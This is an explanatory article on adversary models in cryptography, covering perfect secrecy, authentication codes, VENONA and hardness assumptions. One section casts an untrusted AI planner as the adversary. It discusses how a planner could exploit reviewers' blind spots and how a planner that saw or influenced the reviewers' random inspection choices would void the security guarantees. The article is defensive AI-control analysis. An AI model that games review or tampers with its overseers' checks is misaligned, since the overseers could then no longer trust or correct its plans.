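# Computationally Bounded and Unbounded Adversaries in Security Definitions

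## What a security definition says about the attacker

In cryptography, a security definition states precisely what it means for a system to withstand attack. It specifies a goal, such as keeping the content of a message from an eavesdropper; what the attacker may do, such as listening to the line, altering messages or taking control of some participants; and how much the attacker can compute, which some definitions leave unlimited. Cryptographers call this attacker the adversary, a term that stands for the most damaging strategy the definition allows, regardless of motive.

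In the early days of modern cryptography, before the field used security definitions, designers defended their algorithms with heuristic arguments, and an algorithm counted as secure until someone found an attack (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*). With a definition, a designer can try to prove that no adversary of a stated kind defeats a stated security goal. The theorem does not cover an adversary who does something the definition left out or who has more computing power than it allows.

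### Parties, protocols and corruption

Much of the vocabulary comes from secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography where several participants compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A party is any participant, whether a person, a company or a computer. A protocol is the set of instructions that determines each party's next message from its input, its random numbers and the messages it has received so far.

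Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara want to know the total of their salaries without revealing their own. They count in thousands and use only the whole numbers from 0 to 999, wrapping round at 1,000 as a clock does at 12. Ana earns 50. She picks 412 and 873 at random, then chooses 765 so that the three add up to 2,050, which wraps round to 50. She keeps 412, sends 873 to Ben and sends 765 to Clara. Ben and Clara split their salaries in the same way. Each of them then adds up the three numbers they hold and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals add up, again wrapping round, to the total of the salaries. Ben learns nothing about Ana's salary from 873, because she would have been just as likely to send it if she earned 500.

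*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes the standard way to define security for such a protocol, which is to compare it with an "ideal world". In that world, everyone hands their input to a completely trusted party, who computes the answer and returns it. The real protocol is secure if, for any effect an adversary can achieve in the real world, some adversary could achieve the same effect in the ideal world. This avoids having to list everything that must not happen, since nobody would know when the list was complete. The proof usually builds a simulator, an algorithm that gets only what the adversary would see in the ideal world and uses it to produce a fake record of the real run. If nobody can tell the fake record from the real one, the real one contained nothing beyond what the adversary would see in the ideal world.

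The adversary acts through the parties it controls, called the corrupted parties. The main choice in the second part of the definition is how these parties behave. A semi-honest adversary has them follow the protocol exactly, but it keeps every message and tries to learn more from the messages than it should. A malicious adversary may have them do anything. Bar-Ilan University's *Secure Computation and Efficiency* (2011), a set of lecture slides, also lists a covert adversary, which will cheat in any way but wants to avoid getting caught.

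The salary protocol is secure against a semi-honest Ben but not against a malicious one. A malicious Ben can wait until Ana and Clara have announced their subtotals, then announce whatever number produces the total he wants. He still has his true subtotal, so he alone knows the real total. Ben could lie in the ideal world too, by telling the trusted party that he earns 900, but he would have to choose his lie before learning anything about the others.

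Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek give two reasons to define the semi-honest adversary despite its apparent weakness. Designers often build protocols secure against malicious adversaries from protocols secure against semi-honest ones. The semi-honest adversary also fits some real cases, such as a participant who acts honestly today but whose stored records a thief might copy next year.

A definition also states how many parties the adversary may corrupt. This is usually written as t out of n, meaning that the guarantees hold as long as at most t of the n parties are corrupted. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these protocols, calls the case t < n/2 an honest majority; with five parties, that allows two corrupted ones. In the salary example, n is 3 and t is 1. If Ben and Clara collude, they can subtract their own salaries from the total to get Ana's, and no protocol that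 reveals the total to them could prevent this.

### Behaviour and computing power are separate choices

How an adversary behaves does not determine how much it can compute. The Bar-Ilan slides put "adversarial behavior" and "adversarial power" under separate headings, and De Viti and colleagues describe computing power as an orthogonal dimension of the threat model. This gives four combinations of behavior and power, and cryptographers have protocols for each.

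| | Adversary limited to feasible computation | Adversary with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | Yao's garbled circuits | BGW, basic version |
| Malicious | GMW compiler | BGW, version with checks against cheating |

In Yao's two-party protocol, one party writes the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts each gate's table. The other party can decrypt only the entries that match their two inputs. An adversary with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and read the remaining entries. The GMW compiler, named after Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, starts from a protocol for semi-honest parties and makes each party attach a proof to every message, which shows that the party followed the instructions and reveals nothing else. It also relies on encryption that an unlimited adversary could break.

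BGW, named after Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, works more like the salary protocol: the parties hold random-looking pieces of each secret. A small group cannot recover the secret from its pieces, however much computing power it has. This protection requires a limit on the number of corrupted parties, and the limit is lower if they are malicious. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007) gives the limit for malicious parties in the 1988 result as fewer than n/3, provided that each pair of parties shares private random keys.

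One adversary can have more computing power than another but less freedom to deviate from the protocol. A semi-honest Ben with unlimited computing power can break any garbled circuit but never sends a false message, whereas a malicious Ben with a laptop can send false messages but cannot break the encryption. A protocol that is secure against one of them may be insecure against the other.

### Feasible, polynomial and negligible

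Limiting the adversary's computation only makes sense if some attacks are possible in theory but infeasible in practice. The mathematician John Nash made this point to the US National Security Agency in 1955, in letters that stayed classified until 2012. He wrote that once an enemy has seen about as many bits of enciphered message as the key contains, the key is more or less determined, but the cipher may still be secure "in a practical sense" if the calculation needed to find the key is long enough. LibreTexts' *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation* reproduces the passage.

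LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a Computationally Infeasible Attack* estimates the cost of attacks at the rates Amazon charges to rent computers. Running 2⁵⁰ clock cycles costs about $3.50, 2⁷⁵ cycles around $130 million, and 2⁹² cycles about $20 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the United States. It puts 2¹²⁸ cycles at a billion human civilisations' worth of effort. Prices have changed and will change again, but a tenfold fall lets an attacker with the same budget double the number of cycles little more than three times.

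A definition can express this with explicit numbers. An encryption scheme is (2¹²⁰, 2⁻⁴⁰)-secure if no adversary that runs for 2¹²⁰ steps can tell the encryptions of two messages apart with an advantage (its edge over blind guessing) greater than 2⁻⁴⁰. The lecture notes *Relaxing Security* illustrate this bound with a machine that has done 2⁶⁰ operations a second since the Big Bang, which would gain an advantage of less than one in a trillion. These are the numbers that matter in practice, but according to the University of Edinburgh's *Computational Secrecy* slides, they depend on the exact model of the computer and do not lead to a clean theory.

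Theorists usually introduce a security parameter, n, and let it grow. One can think of n as the length of the key in bits; 128 is a typical value. The honest users choose it, and the adversary knows it. Cryptographers count an attack as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. Doubling the key from 128 to 256 bits multiplies n³ by eight, but it multiplies the 2ⁿ steps needed to try every key by 2¹²⁸. Longer keys therefore make brute force far harder while adding only a little work for the honest users.

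The adversary's chance of success also has to be negligible, meaning that as n grows, it eventually drops below one over every polynomial in n. By this test 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not, even though 1/n¹⁰⁰ is far smaller at n = 128 (2⁻⁷⁰⁰ against 2⁻¹²⁸) and stays smaller until n reaches about 1,000. So a proof in these terms describes a trend and does not by itself show that any particular key length is secure. Theorists accept this oddity because an adversary who repeats a negligible-chance attack a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success.

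More computing time does not help with some attacks, such as guessing, in one try, a random value that an honest party is about to choose. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek use a separate security parameter for these attacks, typically 40 or 80, alongside the parameter of 128 or 256 for offline computation. With a parameter of 40, the total chance of a break is 2⁻⁴⁰ plus a negligible term that depends on the adversary's resources. For an adversary with unlimited computation, they require that term to be zero.

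From this come the grades of guarantee:

- Perfect security: what the adversary sees has exactly the same probabilities whatever the secret is, so it gains nothing however long it computes (the one-time pad is the classic example).
- Statistical security: every adversary, however long it computes, gains at most some tiny fixed advantage.
- Computational security: every adversary limited to feasible computation gains at most a negligible advantage, provided that some problem really is as hard as people believe.

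Information-theoretic security includes both perfect and statistical security, but authors use the terms loosely. De Viti and colleagues write "information-theoretic (perfect)", while Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek treat "information-theoretic", "unconditional" and "statistical" as synonyms.

### An AI planner as the adversary

The same three questions arise in AI safety proposals where the untrusted participant is an AI system. Drexler's *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems* argues against handing a large task, such as building a factory or developing a drug, to one opaque agent that plans and acts by itself. Instead, generative models would propose plans, separate critics would help people choose among them, and other systems would carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps. Davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes a related design, since superseded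 by his programme Safeguarded AI. As summarized in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, it also separates planning from acting. In the simplest version, a planner proposes a plan, an evaluator decides whether it may go ahead, and an executor does only what the evaluator has approved.

People might be able to check a plan instead of trusting the planner. *How could we know that an AGI system will have good consequences?* lists this option as "output evaluation", in which the system only outputs plans and people review each plan closely enough that the system's own aims stop mattering. That is plausible when the evaluator understands the plan at least as well as the planner does. Drexler says explicitly that his scheme does not guarantee this, since "division of labor does not imply division of competence" and an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of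 the roles.

A reviewer models the planner as an adversary, even though it may be well-meaning, mainly because the reviewer cannot tell whether it is. A guarantee against a malicious planner covers every plan the planner could submit, including an honest planner's mistakes, so the reviewer does not have to determine the planner's intent. Also, if developers train or choose planners by how often their plans pass review, they will select for plans that exploit the reviewer's blind spots along with good plans, even if nobody intends it.

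Drexler would resist assuming a "powerful, potentially deceptive agent" by default. He treats such an agent as a feature of the single-agent model, and he expects that organised AI systems will usually do approximately what people intend. He may be right about most systems, and a reviewer who uses a worst-case model will reject some good plans and run some unnecessary checks. But an expectation about what usually happens is of limited use for judging a plan whose failure could not be undone.

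Cryptographic conventions need adjustment when applied to AI agents. Villa and colleagues, who define security games for these agents, assume the attacker is a malicious actor other than the model, and they classify harm from the model's own shortcomings as a safety issue. With an untrusted planner, the model is the attacker. The first part of the definition is also harder to apply. In the salary example, the goal is a sum, which is easy to write down. For general-purpose AI systems, they argue, neither correctness nor usefulness can be defined algorithmically, and their formal treatment assumes a test that returns true for acceptable results. A reviewer of plans would need such a test, or a workable substitute, before any theorem about the planner could mean much.

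A computational security definition limits how many steps an attacker can run, but not how cleverly it chooses them. It covers every algorithm within that limit, including those no one has thought of. It therefore covers an attacker that is far more ingenious than the scheme's reviewers but runs on ordinary hardware.

The attacker's ingenuity still matters, because the guarantee depends on a belief about the best possible algorithm, and people base that belief on the algorithms they know. Trying 2¹²⁸ keys would take all the computers on Earth longer than the lifetime of the universe. But in *Computational Security*, a chapter of his lecture notes, the computer scientist Boaz Barak warns that the failure of this method does not rule out a different attack. If an attacker found one, they could break the cipher without more computing power, and the hardness assumption would have been false all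 along.

An algorithm can also exist without anyone being able to use it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Because there are more files than outputs, two different files with the same output must exist, and so must a very short program that prints both. The program would run almost instantly, but nobody knows how to write it. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, argue that the set of all algorithms within a time limit is for this reason a poor model of what an attacker can do. For human attackers, the definition is cautious, since it grants them programs that they could never find. A superhuman planner might find more of these programs, though nobody knows how many more.

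A reviewer who limits the planner to feasible computation must estimate both the hardware it has and the mathematics it knows. The hardware is much easier to estimate, because a planner runs on physical machines, and people could not build machines capable of 2¹²⁸ steps. Treating the planner as computationally unlimited removes the need for either estimate, but it also rules out every protocol in the left-hand column of the table.

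## Security against an attacker with unlimited computing power

Some protections can be assessed without estimating the attacker's computing power or mathematical knowledge. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon asked how secure a cipher is when the enemy has "unlimited time and manpower" to analyse an intercepted message. He assumed that the enemy knows the cipher and the probability of each key being chosen, but not the key itself. Shannon admitted that this assumption was pessimistic but thought it realistic in the long run, because users of a cipher must expect the enemy to find out how it works.

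Shannon described the enemy's knowledge as a list of probabilities. Suppose the sender will answer a question with "yes" or "no", and the enemy thinks "yes" 90% likely. When the ciphertext (the enciphered message) arrives, the enemy revises that figure. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the revised probabilities always equal the original ones, whatever the ciphertext and whatever the enemy believed at the start. By Bayes' theorem, the revised probability of a message M after seeing ciphertext C is

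P(M | C) = P(M) × P(C | M) / P(C).

P(M | C) equals P(M) for every message exactly when P(C | M) = P(C), meaning that each ciphertext is equally likely under every message.

Shannon gives a cipher for a single "yes" or "no" that meets this condition. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. The sender picks the key by tossing a fair coin. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 90% before the enemy intercepts anything. An intercepted 0 came either from "yes" with key A (probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45) or from "no" with key B (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). The revised probability of "yes" is 0.45 / 0.50, which is still 90%.

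The enemy does learn that somebody sent something. Shannon's remedy is to encipher a blank and send that whenever there is nothing to say.

### The one-time pad

The same method works for longer messages, one symbol at a time. According to *The two-time pad* (2018), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, Gilbert Vernam developed encryption with a tape of key symbols, and Joseph Mauborgne suggested using each tape only once.

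Suppose a client wants to send a broker the order SELL. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, SELL is 18, 4, 11, 11. The client and the broker already share four random numbers, 9, 21, 3 and 14. The client adds them to the message, wrapping round at 26, and gets 1, 25, 14, 25, or BZOZ. The broker subtracts the same numbers to recover SELL.

An attacker who intercepts BZOZ can try every key, but other keys produce other sensible orders:

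| Order | Key that turns it into BZOZ |
|---|---|
| SELL | 9, 21, 3, 14 |
| HOLD | 20, 11, 3, 22 |
| WAIT | 5, 25, 6, 6 |

There are 456,976 four-letter strings, and each is encrypted to BZOZ by exactly one key. The client was equally likely to pick any of these keys. An attacker who decrypts BZOZ with every key gets each four-letter string once, and could have written that list without intercepting anything. The number 873 that Ana sent to Ben in the salary example hides her salary for the same reason.

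### Why the key cannot be shorter

The pad uses up as much key as there is message, and Shannon proved that no cipher with perfect secrecy can do better. The proof only involves counting. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, splits it into three lemmas:

1. Fix one key. The receiver has to be able to decipher, so this key must turn different messages into different ciphertexts. There are therefore at least as many ciphertexts as messages.
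2. Now fix one message, say SELL. For every ciphertext, some key must lead to it from SELL. If no key led from SELL to BZOZ, an attacker who saw BZOZ could cross SELL off the list, and its probability would have changed.
3. Each key turns SELL into only one ciphertext. Reaching all of them takes at least as many keys as there are ciphertexts, and so at least as many keys as there are messages.

There are 2ᴸ messages of L bits, so a perfectly secret cipher for them needs at least 2ᴸ keys, and writing down the chosen key takes at least L bits.

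The required key length depends on the number of possible messages rather than their written length. A client who only ever sends one of four orders could number them and use a two-bit key. More generally, the uncertainty in the key, measured in bits, must be at least the uncertainty in the message (Maurer, *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, 1999).

Two people who share no secret at the start cannot escape the bound by talking first. The lecture slides *Information-Theoretic Cryptography* (Maurer, 2005) show that an unlimited attacker who hears everything they say also learns any key they agree on. So public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the owner can decrypt, is never secure against an unlimited attacker. The attacker can encrypt every possible message with every possible random choice until one result matches the intercepted ciphertext.

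Both results assume that the attacker receives a perfect copy of everything, but real channels are noisy. Maurer reports that if a satellite broadcasts random bits and the attacker mishears as few as one in a thousand, two people with far worse receivers can still agree on a secret key by discussing in public what they heard. Quantum key distribution relies on a physical limit on what an eavesdropper can measure.

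### What an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ means

Few physical sources of randomness are perfect, so cryptographers need to measure how far a real system falls short. Suppose the coin in the yes-or-no cipher comes up "key A" 51% of the time. Then "yes" encrypts to 0 with probability 0.51, and "no" does so with probability 0.49.

The statistical distance between two probability distributions P and Q is half the sum, over all outcomes x, of the differences |P(x) − Q(x)|. Here the outcomes are 0 and 1, the probabilities of each differ by 0.02, and the distance is 0.02. This is also the largest advantage any attacker can have in telling the two messages apart. An attacker who answers "yes" on seeing a 0 does so 51% of the time when the message is "yes" and 49% of the time when it is "no", and the advantage is the difference between these two rates. If both messages were equally likely, the attacker guesses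 correctly 51% of the time instead of 50%. More computing time does not improve this, because the ciphertext contains no other information about the message.

An advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ is about one in 1.1 trillion. According to a lemma in Maurer's slides, if a key is at distance d from a perfectly random one, we can define a perfectly random key that equals it except with probability d. A system that would be perfect with an ideal key is therefore still perfect with a key at distance 2⁻⁴⁰, apart from one chance in 1.1 trillion. These chances add up, so after a million messages, each with its own key, the total chance of a failure could be about one in a million.

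Allowing the attacker a tiny advantage does little to shorten the key, though. Suppose the key is one bit shorter than the message. An unlimited attacker can decrypt the ciphertext with every key, which gives a list of at most half of all possible messages. The true message is always on the list, but a message picked at random is on it at most half the time. So there must be two messages that the attacker can tell apart with an advantage of at least one half.

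### Authentication

The one-time pad hides a message but does not protect it from alteration. An attacker who guesses that the order is SELL can, without knowing the key, add 15, 10, 0 and 18 to the letters of BZOZ, wrapping round at 26, and send on QJOR. The broker deciphers this as HOLD.

To make tampering detectable, the client can attach a tag that only someone with a second secret key could compute. *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (Wegman and Carter, 1981) gives a general way to do this with provable security. The sender uses a secret function to reduce the message to a short number, then hides that number with a one-time pad.

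The simplest example uses ordinary arithmetic with a prime number p. The client and the broker share two secret random numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1. The message m is also a number in this range, and its tag is

tag = a·m + b mod p,

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 101, a = 17, b = 42 and m = 5, the sum is 85 + 42 = 127, and the tag is 26. The broker does the same calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

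Suppose an unlimited attacker sees the message 5 with the tag 26 and wants the broker to accept 6 instead. The attacker knows that 5a + b leaves remainder 26 when divided by 101. For each of the 101 possible values of a, exactly one value of b satisfies this (b = 26 for a = 0, b = 21 for a = 1, and so on), and all 101 pairs are equally likely. The right tag for 6 is the remainder of 6a + b, which is the same as the remainder of 26 + a. Since a could be anything from 0 to 100, so could the tag. The right tag is 43, but the attacker has no reason to prefer it to any other number and succeeds with probability 1/101.

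The same holds for every other message m′. Its correct tag is 26 + (m′ − 5)·a, and because 101 is prime, multiplying the 101 values of a by any nonzero number gives 101 different results. The code would be much weaker with a modulus of 100. An attacker could change the message by 50, which would change the tag by 50a. This is 0 if a is even and 50 if a is odd, so a guess would succeed half the time.

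No code with a key of this size can do better. Maurer shows that, for any authentication code used once, the attacker's best chance is at least one over the square root of the number of keys. There are 101 × 101 = 10,201 keys here, so the bound is 1/101. In effect, half of the key protects against a message forged from scratch and the other half against a replacement for a genuine one. To reduce the chance to about 2⁻⁴⁰, the client and broker would use a prime near 2⁴⁰ and a key of 80 bits.

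The attacker always has some chance of guessing correctly, but can test a guess only by sending it to the broker. Each rejection eliminates one value, so an attacker who can keep trying succeeds by the 101st attempt. The broker can prevent this by refusing further messages after a few bad tags.

If the client reuses the key to send the message 6 with its tag of 43, the attacker can recover the key by subtracting one equation from the other to get a = 17, and then b = 42. One fix is to keep a and use a fresh b for each message, so that each further message needs only one new number. Carter and Wegman also found secret functions that can be specified with a key much shorter than the message, so authentication, unlike secrecy, does not need a key as long as the message.

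### An oracle with one ciphertext

Suppose an attacker can consult an oracle that answers any mathematical question instantly and correctly. It can factor any number and search any set of keys. If the attacker gives it the ciphertext BZOZ and asks which order it encrypts, the oracle cannot determine the answer, because BZOZ is consistent with every four-letter string. It can only list the 456,976 pairs of key and message that fit.

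The oracle might still help the attacker guess by calculating, from the client's past trades and the day's prices, that SELL is 90% likely. But it could have calculated this before the client sent anything. Perfect secrecy guarantees that the ciphertext does not improve the guess, whether the attacker uses the oracle or an AI planner far more capable than its reviewers. It does not stop an attacker from guessing well from other information.

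The situation changes if the key is short. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same amount, so it has only 26 keys. Shannon calculated the probability of each possible reading for a message that begins "creases to". After three letters, four readings were still fairly likely. After four letters there were two, and the wrong one was more likely, at 63% to 37%. After five letters only the right one remained.

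Shannon also estimated that, for most ciphers, the amount of ciphertext needed to narrow the possibilities to one is the size of the key divided by the redundancy of the language. He put the redundancy of English at about 0.7 decimal digits a letter. A modern 128-bit key is equivalent to about 38.5 decimal digits, so about 55 letters are enough. The oracle could read almost any email encrypted with such a key if the email were at least a sentence or two long. Nash described this situation in his letters to the NSA.

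A long key fails in a similar way if the sender uses it twice. Suppose the client sends HOLD the next day with the same four numbers, which gives the ciphertext QJOR. If the attacker subtracts QJOR from BZOZ letter by letter, the key cancels out and leaves 11, 16, 0, 8, the same result as SELL minus HOLD. From the 0, the attacker learns that the two messages have the same third letter. Any guess at one message also determines the other. If the first order was WAIT, the second must have been LKIL, so WAIT is almost certainly wrong. With longer messages, usually only one pair of texts makes sense.

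### VENONA

Soviet diplomats and spies sent telegrams encrypted with reused one-time pads during the Second World War. Their clerks replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook and then added random numbers from a pad. In February 1943 the US Army's codebreakers at Arlington Hall, in Virginia, began a secret project, later codenamed VENONA, to study the telegrams. That October the codebreaker Richard Hallock found signs that key had been reused in the trade messages.

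According to *VENONA*, a short NSA history in the Cryptologic Almanac, the pads' manufacturer produced about 35,000 duplicate pages and sent the copies to users far apart. Genevieve Feinstein worked out how to find messages that shared a page. Each telegram included a few unenciphered digits of the pad, so the same digits in the same position in two telegrams revealed a shared page. A trade office's telegram about supplies might share a page with a KGB report on its agents.

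After removing the pad, the analysts still had to reconstruct the codebook. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old KGB telegram that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. The decrypts exposed spies including Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, and the work continued until 1980.

The analysts could read only text that the Soviets had encrypted with duplicated pad pages. They could read 49% of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. NSA attributes the low figure for 1942 mainly to the small number of pages the Soviets had duplicated, although that year's codebook was also harder to reconstruct. Where the Soviets had used the pad only once, the translations have gaps marked "unrecoverable", which the analysts could not fill in nearly four decades of work.

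Accounts differ on why the duplication happened. Cryptologic Almanac attributes it to the German advance on Moscow. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, thinks wartime pressure was the probable reason but says that nobody knows. A Light Blue Touchpaper post concludes that reuse was policy all along, citing a declassified account by the British codebreaker John Tiltman, who reported that the Soviets had allowed clerks to use pads twice since introducing them in 1928. The yearly figures fit a wartime lapse better, since a standing policy should have made many more of the 1942 messages readable. Tiltman may have been describing an earlier practice.

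### What the proofs take for granted

Shannon's theorem rules out every attack that works by computing on the ciphertext. An attacker who records the ciphertext BZOZ today and waits fifty years for better computers gains nothing. But the theorem assumes that the key is truly random, that the attacker has not seen it, and that the sender uses it only once.

An internal history by the NSA (1995) lists three ways to break a one-time pad system like the Soviet one: obtain the pads, learn exactly how their makers chose the numbers and replicate the process, or exploit reuse of the pads. It also records that the United States broke a German diplomatic one-time pad system during the Second World War.

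It is easy to use a pad that looks random but isn't. If a program expands a 128-bit seed into a long pad, there are at most 2¹²⁸ possible pads, whatever their length. An unlimited attacker can try them all, so the cipher is no stronger than any other with a 128-bit key. The key is also as long as the message, so keeping it secret is just as large a task. The users gain only the freedom to deliver the key in advance, when they have a safe way to do so.

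Maurer generalises the point in his lecture slides, writing, "Every security proof is relative to assumptions!" His list includes the hardness of certain problems, limits on the adversary's computing power or memory, the existence of randomness, the independence of the parties' secrets from what the adversary knows, the honest behaviour of the people and machines involved, the tamper-resistance of devices and the correctness of quantum theory. Information-theoretic security does not depend on hard problems or limited computing power. Most of the other assumptions remain, but Maurer notes that computational security also needs random, independent keys, so an information-theoretic proof does not add that assumption.

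Independence may be the hardest of these conditions to secure when the planner is an untrusted AI. If reviewers rely on a secret random choice, such as which parts of a plan to inspect, the planner's computing power doesn't matter, but they need to know that the planner has not seen the random numbers or influenced how they are generated. If the planner wrote the software that generates the numbers, the security proof no longer applies.

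## Security that rests on hard problems

Perfect secrecy is impractical for most people because the two parties need a key as long as everything they will ever send each other, and a private way to share it beforehand. Someone who types a card number into the website of a shop they have never used has neither. Their browser agrees on a key with the shop over a public network, and the key is only a few hundred bits long. An attacker with unlimited computing power who recorded the exchange could recover the card number, so the customer relies on real attackers being unable to finish the necessary calculation.

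### Telling two distributions apart

In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) gave the definition that cryptographers still build on. An encryption scheme is secure if no feasible algorithm can tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of another, even if the attacker chose both messages. They proved that such a scheme also has semantic security, which adapts Shannon's perfect secrecy to attackers with limited computing power. An attacker who sees the ciphertext can feasibly work out nothing about the message that they couldn't have worked out without it.

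The general notion is computational indistinguishability. Take two probability distributions, X and Y, and give an algorithm D a sample from one of them. D outputs 1 or 0, and its advantage is

|P(D outputs 1 on a sample from X) − P(D outputs 1 on a sample from Y)|.

The statistical distance between X and Y is the largest advantage that an algorithm can have with no limit on its running time. X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible advantage. In the concrete version, X and Y are (t, ε)-indistinguishable if no algorithm that runs for at most t steps has an advantage above ε.

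The statistical and computational measures can give nearly opposite results. A program that expands a 128-bit seed into a pad of a million bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible pads, so its statistical distance from a truly random pad is at least 1 − 2⁻⁹⁹⁹˒⁸⁷². Yet if the program is a well-designed pseudorandom generator, no known feasible algorithm can tell its pads from random ones noticeably better than by guessing.

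Goldwasser and Micali's definition also requires encryption to be random. If a public-key scheme always turned "yes" into the same number, an attacker could encrypt "yes" with the published key and compare the result with an intercepted message. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time. In a simplified version, the receiver picks two large primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and publishes their product N. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number and takes the remainder after dividing by N. To send a 1, the sender does the same and subtracts the result from N.

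With the primes 7 and 11, N is 77. If the sender's random number is 10, its square is 100, which leaves 23 when divided by 77. So 23 is an encryption of 0, and 54, which is 77 − 23, is an encryption of 1. The receiver, who knows the primes, divides by 7. Squares can leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4, and 54 leaves 5, so it must stand for a 1. Someone who knows only N cannot make this check. When N has several hundred digits, nobody knows a fast way to tell the two kinds of number apart, and the scheme's hardness assumption is that no fast way exists.

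### Reductions

A cryptographer who claims that a scheme is secure because some problem is hard has to prove it with a reduction, a procedure that turns any efficient attack on the scheme into an efficient algorithm for the problem. If the problem is hard, no such attack exists.

Suppose the client from the earlier examples now sends the broker a long file of orders, encrypted by adding a pad that a generator made from a 128-bit seed. The attacker knows that the file is either the sell file or the hold file. If the two are equally likely, an attack that tells their encryptions apart with advantage ε guesses right with probability ½ + ε/2.

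Anyone with this attack can also test whether a given string s came from the generator or is truly random:

1. Toss a coin to choose the sell file or the hold file.
2. Add s to the chosen file and run the attack on the result.
3. If the attack guesses the file correctly, answer "generated". Otherwise answer "random".

If s is truly random, the ciphertext contains no information about the coin, and the attack guesses the coin correctly exactly half the time. If s came from the generator, the attack guesses correctly with probability ½ + ε/2. The test therefore has an advantage of ε/2, and it takes barely longer than the attack. So if no algorithm running for 2¹⁰⁰ steps can tell the generator's output from random strings with an advantage above 2⁻⁴¹, no attacker running for slightly less time can tell the files apart with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰.

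Reductions usually prove a weaker guarantee than the assumption they start from. If the client sends 1,000 files, each with a pad from a fresh seed, the proof replaces the generated pads with random ones one at a time. An attacker who can tell the first stage from the last with advantage ε can tell some two neighbouring stages apart with advantage at least ε/1,000. The guarantee for 1,000 files is therefore a thousand times weaker than for one, and designers who want a particular level of security have to start from a harder problem to compensate.

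Reductions let cryptographers concentrate on a few problems that many people have tried to solve, instead of worrying about thousands of schemes separately. They do not show that those problems are hard.

### Why P ≠ NP is necessary and may not be enough

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the possible groups.

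If P equals NP, the pseudorandom generator fails. Deciding whether some 128-bit seed produces a given pad is an NP problem, because checking a proposed seed takes only one run of the generator. An attacker with a polynomial-time algorithm for NP problems could therefore solve it. The same argument applies to public-key encryption and digital signatures. A polynomial-time algorithm could still take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is why Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at NIST, the US standards agency, says in Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) that almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". The one-time pad and Wegman and Carter's tags would remain secure, because their proofs don't assume that any problem is hard.

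A proof that P ≠ NP would not make the generator secure. It would show that every fast algorithm fails on some friendship networks, but an algorithm might still succeed on nearly all the networks anyone could produce. Users pick their keys at random, so a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key. Users also need a way to create the hard problem together with its solution, because they use the solution to decrypt.

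### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Russell Impagliazzo (1995) sorted the possibilities into five worlds. He explained them by imagining a teacher who wants to set the young Gauss a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer the class can check.

| World | The teacher's position | Cryptography based on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica (P = NP) | Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the class can check | None |
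| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | None |
| Pessiland | The teacher can easily produce hard problems, but cannot solve them either | None |
| Minicrypt | The teacher can produce a hard problem along with its answer | Encryption with short shared keys, message authentication, digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | The teacher and a favourite pupil can agree, in front of the class, on a problem that only the two of them can answer | All of the above, and public-key encryption |

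Minicrypt differs from Pessiland in having one-way functions. Such a function is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, no feasible algorithm can find any input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that most computationally secure cryptography can exist only if one-way functions do. In 1990 John Rompel proved that one-way functions are also enough for digital signatures, even though a signature scheme has a public key. Yao's garbled circuits need more, because the party who decrypts the circuit has to fetch the keys for its own input without revealing which ones it wants, and all known ways to do this belong to Cryptomania.

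Most cryptographers act as if we live in Cryptomania, because nobody has published a practical attack on the best public-key schemes. But nobody has ruled out Algorithmica. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that Impagliazzo helped to formulate.

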